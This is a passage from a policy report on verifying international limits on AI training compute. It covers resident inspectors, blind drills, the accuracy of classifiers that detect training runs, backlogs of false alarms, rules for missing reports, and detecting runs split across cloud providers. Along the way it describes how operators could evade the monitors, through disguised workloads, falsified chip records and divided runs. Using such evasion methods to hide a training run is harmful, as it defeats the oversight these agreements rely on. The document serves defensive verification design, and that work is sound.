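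The best precedent for resident inspectors is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, about thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked the vehicles that left it without entering the factory itself. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Guards at a data centre's gate could stop chips from leaving, but they would not notice a forbidden training run inside. Resident inspectors would therefore need daily access to the chips' logs or to the power supply.

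Resident inspectors' pay would be a small expense for such a site. At nuclear inspectors' rates, thirty people would cost $2.4 million to $3.9 million a year, less than leaving 100,000 H100s idle for two days. But a hundred data centres would need 3,000 of them, about thirteen times the number of inspectors in Shavit's estimate. Access may be a greater obstacle than money, because operators would have to tolerate the inspectors every day. An agreement could reserve resident inspectors for the few clusters that can cross the threshold within weeks.

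An overseer should also plan for missed visits. New START, a later treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The two countries suspended these inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, although the IAEA continued its own. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty after invading Ukraine. The limit of 18 covered all sites together, so the same limit applied to 18 data centres would allow an average of one visit a year to each.

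### What inspectors could do with current technology

Several proposals rely on inspectors because the hardware for trustworthy remote reports is not ready. MIRI thinks visits to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras could start almost immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also says periodic and surprise inspections could be used now, but warns that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

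*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a low-technology version in which states declare their data centres and register the chips in them, and inspectors check that a random sample of the chips is there. If routine visits are too infrequent to reveal that someone has moved chips, cameras and controls around the site cover the time between visits. The report suggests concentrating chips in fewer data centres to make this easier. Governments may find it politically difficult to grant the required access.

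This version is mainly meant to locate chips. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections will probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorised training.

The continuous monitoring in the MIRI-linked draft treaty also covers chip use. *Article VII* from If Anyone Builds It lists in-person inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work at the inspectors' own facility. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* says rules on AI development in data centres could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Until then, inspectors may have to visit often to make up for some of the missing hardware.

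Drawing on data from 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues instead recommend continuous monitoring as the main method for AI, with visits to investigate anomalies and routine visits to the most important sites. In their data, international inspection bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Their recommendation suits the time limits well because remote records can arrive daily and inspectors can concentrate on checking whether those records are true.

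### Checking a year of remote records

Even a yearly visit can help confirm that the remote records were true and complete. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100s secretly trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP over the past year and sent false records for the chips it used. At 40% utilisation, the run would have needed about 7,900 chips for the whole year. Inspectors who examine 28 of the operator's chips at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one that was used in the run, and examining 56 raises the chance to 99%. A faster run would have used more chips and been easier to find. The inspectors would then have to recognise the deception, either from a mismatch between the chip's log and the records the overseer received or from signs of tampering on the chip.

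Checking completeness means looking for chips that never reported. Inspectors can count the chips in the server rooms and compare serial numbers with the registry. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking building plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to rule out hidden rooms with undeclared clusters. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) stresses that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have a reliable record of what should be there. The overseer could also compare the site's electricity use with the activity in the records, although this would probably reveal only large discrepancies.

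Operators may try to deceive inspectors during a visit. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection. The paper recommends that inspectors check the identity of everyone who represents the company against documents submitted in advance.

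In the worked example, an overseer that receives daily uploads and visits once a year can stop a run within 22 days if the records are true. If the operator can falsify them convincingly, the overseer has to wait for the next visit, and stopping the run can take up to 386 days. An overseer that does not trust the chips should therefore apply the limit on the reporting interval to its visits too, which means visiting at least every 69 days to stop a 90-day run.

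Cameras and seals could allow longer gaps between visits. The IAEA uses both on stored nuclear material, so it can rely on an earlier count if nobody has opened the containers since. In a data centre, an operator tampering with 7,900 chips by hand would have to open about a thousand servers, assuming eight chips in each, and a camera over the racks would probably record this. The overseer would need to receive the pictures within days, because inspectors would not see footage kept in the building until their yearly visit.

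## Testing whether warnings arrive in time

The worked example assumes that an overseer needs 2 days to recognise a run, 5 to analyse and confirm it, and 14 to stop it. An overseer can replace these guesses with measurements by asking an operator to run a harmless training job and timing how long the overseer's staff take to find it. Much of the monitoring technology is still unbuilt or untested, so Baker and colleagues recommend voluntary pilot programmes for companies and *red teaming*, in which people try to defeat the system.

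### Timing a drill

In an announced drill, everyone knows the date. This tests whether the equipment works, but it measures speed poorly because the analysts are waiting for the alarm. In a blind drill, only a few managers on each side know about the test, so the analysts treat its records like any others.

The test job can be small. Running a thousand H100s for two days costs about $43,000 at the chip prices used earlier, and the overseer can lower its alarm threshold for that cluster so that the job exceeds it. Somebody then records when each step happens.

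| Time to write down | Delay that ends there |
|---|---|
| The job starts | |
| The software could first have recognised it (worked out afterwards from the records) | *s*, recognisable signal |
| The records arrive | *R*, waiting for the report |
| The software raises an alarm | *p*, transfer and analysis |
| An analyst opens the alarm | *p*, including time in a queue |
| The overseer confirms the finding | *c*, confirmation |
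| Officials decide to stop the job | *A*, decision |
| The chips stop | *A*, delivery and compliance |

A cooperative operator will obey a practice order faster than one with something to hide, so the measured action time is a minimum.

The average drill time can meet the deadline even when some drills miss it. Suppose ten drills take 14, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 19, 22 and 38 days from start to stop. The average is 19 days, well within a 29-day deadline, but one run in ten would have crossed the threshold. A test job that nobody notices is worse, because it has no finishing time and drops out of the average unless the overseer counts it as late. The overseer should therefore publish the slowest result and the share of drills that met the deadline, along with the average.

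Ten successful drills in a row would be weak evidence that warnings reliably arrive in time, because a system that is late a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of that result. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of warnings arrive in time, an overseer needs 59 drills without a failure, or slightly more than one a week for a year. Some drills should begin just after a report has gone out, and others on a Friday evening or before a public holiday, because warnings must arrive in time even in the worst case.

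### Tests of the software

The best-documented test of the software alone is by Rahman and Tajdari, whose classifier reached 98.2% accuracy. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to current data-centre chips. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 used a finished one, and 185 did other work such as scientific simulation, video processing or cryptocurrency mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs. The runs totalled only about 117 chip-hours, so most lasted minutes.

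The software calculates 166 numbers from each 30-second window of readings, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. It then classifies the window by a vote among 400 decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple checks to those numbers. Rahman and Tajdari divided the runs into five groups, trained the software on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They kept all windows from a run in the same group, so they never tested the software on a run they had also used to train it.

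The 98.2% is the share of windows that the software classified correctly across both disguised and undisguised runs. It did better on undisguised work, making no mistakes on new runs when its training data included the same chip model and almost none on chip models it had not seen. Unfamiliar kinds of work were harder. Rahman and Tajdari trained an early version only on undisguised work, leaving out one ordinary workload, and it averaged 97.6% when tested on the missing workload.

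They tested disguises in the same way, by leaving out one of 20 types at a time. The software recognised an average of 95.2% of disguised training when the person disguising it had no access to the software's inner workings. It recognised at least 99.6% when the training used several chips at once. The second result is more relevant to an overseer because a forbidden run uses thousands of chips, but the largest machine in the experiments had eight. Rahman and Tajdari expect training on large clusters to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, but nobody can be sure until somebody tests it at that scale.

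The experiments also left out chips from other makers, as well as servers that answer many users at once, which are common in AI data centres. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, which tries to detect training from patterns in power draw, used only one chip.

All the accuracy figures depend on genuine readings. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors* describes a follow-up project that will use physical sensors, because somebody could falsify software readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes giving the chip small tasks and timing them, so the overseer need not trust the chip's firmware or counters. Even an ordinary power meter may help. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests on one desktop computer, some disguised workloads made the rest of the machine draw much more power than honest training did, and the graphics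 chip's own readings did not include that extra power.

### How false alarms turn into delay

If an overseer checks 1,000 workloads a day and misjudges 1.8% of them, it has 18 wrong results a day to resolve. This assumes one judgement per workload. Judging every window separately would produce far more false alarms, as with the power-draw test.

The figure of 18 also assumes that training is as common in real life as in the test data, where it made up roughly two thirds of the windows. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 workloads are training. The software misses 1.1% of training, so it would overlook one such job about every nine days. But its false-alarm rate is about 3%, so it would wrongly flag about 30 of the other 990 workloads each day. Only ten of the about 40 daily alarms would be for real training, and most or all of that training might be lawful.

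Suppose the overseer's staff can resolve 35 alarms a day, five fewer than arrive. After seven weeks the backlog is 245 alarms, so a new one waits seven days before anybody looks at it. With daily reports, the example's worst-case total rises from 22 days to 29, which uses up the whole crossing time of a 100,000-chip cluster. This happens even though the software is still as accurate and the reports still arrive daily. Two or three more analysts could prevent the backlog.

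Analysts can also take the most urgent alarms first. A job on 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so its alarm can wait for weeks, provided that the overseer adds the job to the customer's running total. A job on 100,000 H100s would reach the same total in about a month, so its alarm cannot wait that long.

An overseer can also reduce false alarms by making the software less sensitive. The software gives each window a probability of being training, and the overseer chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would want a sensitive setting, while a cloud company would accept more misses to avoid bothering honest customers. An overseer could use both settings, reserving the sensitive one for clusters that can cross the threshold quickly.

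Simpler software would probably make the problem worse. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work and measured how much calculation each did per byte of memory traffic. In 101 of them, more than a third, this ratio was in the same range as for training, so a rule based on the ratio alone would have flagged them.

### When a report does not arrive

An overseer also needs a rule for missing reports, because an operator with something to hide could otherwise stop reporting. Baker and colleagues point out that an overseer can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make the refusal itself a breach. The overseer then does not have to prove what the chips were doing.

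But connections do fail, so the rule needs a grace period, *g*, between the day a report is due and the day its absence counts as a finding. In the worst case, the forbidden run began shortly before the last report that arrived. The grace period then adds to all the other delays, and it has to satisfy

g < W − (s + R + p + c + A).

For 100,000 H100s and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, this gives a little under 7 days with daily reports and less than one day with weekly reports. More frequent reporting therefore leaves more room for honest failures, which is a good reason to choose it even where a slower schedule would barely meet the deadline.

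While usage data is missing, the overseer can assume that the whole cluster is training and add that computation to the operator's total. The next table lists suggested steps for the same cluster.

| Time since the report was due | Response | Unrecorded computation, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Ask for an explanation, and for the records by another route | 7% |
| 3 days | Read an independent power meter or send an inspector | 14% |
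| 6 days | Treat the silence as a finding and order a pause | 24% |

If the missing records arrive and match the hashes, the overseer replaces its estimate with the real figure. If they never arrive, the estimate stays in the total. Dropping it would let ten one-day gaps, each short enough to excuse, hide as much training as one ten-day gap could.

A network failure should only delay the records, because the chips continue to sign and store them. If the chips were switched off for repairs, the power meter will show it, and the operator can announce planned work in advance. Failures that affect several unrelated operators at once are easier to believe. Lost records are more suspicious, and the overseer may have to inspect the chips.

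In the first year, the overseer should record how long genuine outages last. If many last more than six days, requiring a second connection would be safer than extending the grace period, because a longer grace period would leave less time to stop a run. If a site can cross the threshold in under four days, there is no time for a grace period, so its chips would have to halt automatically soon after losing contact.

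### Adding up a run split between providers

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) compare dividing a run among several accounts or cloud companies to splitting a bank payment to avoid a report. They conclude that an overseer could probably detect a divided run by combining records, most of which cloud companies already collect.

Seferis and Fist draw their conclusion from stated assumptions, not from an experiment. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host a frontier training run, and that these companies verify their customers' identities and share records of large jobs with each other or with a central body. The records could identify customers by number instead of name.

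Seferis and Fist's method first compares each job's total operations, operations per second, and connection speed between machines with a limit for each. It classifies a job that reaches all three limits as training, and a job that reaches one or two as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the parts of a larger run still enter the records. The overseer then adds up each customer's possible training jobs, whether they run one after another or run side by side and exchange data. It inspects the customer if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

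The speed test can give a much earlier warning than the total. Reaching the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in three years takes about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the test would flag a customer using more than that within days. It would also flag many honest customers. Seferis and Fist accept this because they consider a missed run worse than an unnecessary inspection, and few companies can pay for frontier training. Their position will be harder to maintain as large clusters become more common, because every unnecessary inspection takes staff away from urgent ones.

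The overseer also has to choose a *look-back period*, which is how far back it counts usage. If a 90-day run uses exactly 10²⁶ FLOP at constant speed, no 30-day total exceeds a third of the threshold, so an overseer with a 30-day look-back would never detect it. The period has to be at least as long as the longest run the overseer expects. Seferis and Fist assume that runs typically take about 100 days and that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months. A developer that needed three years or more would fall behind the frontier, and the overseer would have time to react. Eighteen months is therefore a reasonable look-back period, and cloud companies would have to keep their records for at least that long.

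A combined usage total is only as current as the slowest company's latest report. If four companies report daily and a fifth reports monthly, the overseer may have to wait 30 days for the last part of a run divided among all five. This raises the worst-case total in the example from 22 days to 51. Cloud companies that could host parts of the same run should therefore all report as often as the combined run requires.

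The method also relies on each company to recognise training on its own chips. Recognition can improve later, so old records remain useful. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the software recognised every type of disguise once its training data included examples of that type. An overseer that keeps detailed readings for the whole look-back period can search them again after each software update. If the search finds a run that has already ended, the overseer can still correct the running total.

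### Revising the interval as clusters grow

Doubling a cluster's size halves its crossing time but cuts the longest tolerable reporting interval by more than half, because the other delays stay the same. The next table shows this for a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, 40% utilisation and the example's 21 days of other delays.

| H100 chips | Crossing time | Interval must be shorter than |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 181 days | 160 days |
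| 32,000 | 90 days | 69 days |
| 64,000 | 45 days | 24 days |
| 128,000 | 23 days | 1.6 days |
| 256,000 | 11 days | No interval works |

Monthly reports are frequent enough for the first two clusters but too slow for the third. An agreement should therefore specify the formula for calculating the reporting interval, not the interval itself. Operators would declare new chips before connecting them, and the overseer would recalculate the interval each time.

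Regular reviews are still necessary because the overseer cannot tell from the number of chips whether an operator has learned to use them more efficiently. Drills may also reveal that the other delays are longer than the overseer thought. If those delays total 26 days in the slowest drills instead of 21, the limit for a 29-day crossing time falls from 8 days to 3. If the overseer instead cut them to 10 days, even the cluster of 128,000 chips could report every 12 days.

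If an agreement sets intervals only at its reviews, each interval should suit the conditions expected at the next review. Suppose a site's crossing time is 90 days at one review and its capacity doubles every seven months, as the largest data centre's does. By the next review, three months later, the crossing time will be about 67 days. The interval must therefore be shorter than 46 days from the start, although the formula would allow 69 days at the first review.

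The compute threshold may change as well. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that a threshold should come with a mechanism for updating it. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that a given capability takes only about a third as much computation to train a year later, and for this reason they want experts to review their method regularly. If an overseer lowered the threshold to a third to keep pace, every cluster's crossing time would fall to a third. A cluster that also grew 3.3-fold that year would cross the new threshold about ten times as quickly, in 18 days instead of 181. An interval that was comfortable at one yearly review could become useless months before the next, so the overseer should recalculate it whenever the threshold changes.

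If no reporting interval is short enough to catch a run in time, the overseer has to slow the run down or require approval before it starts. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* considers limiting the speed of the connections between chips or groups of chips, since large-scale training depends on fast, sustained communication. Such a limit would make a run take longer to cross the threshold, without any change to the reports. The overseer would have to test how much the limit slows a real training run before allowing a longer reporting interval.
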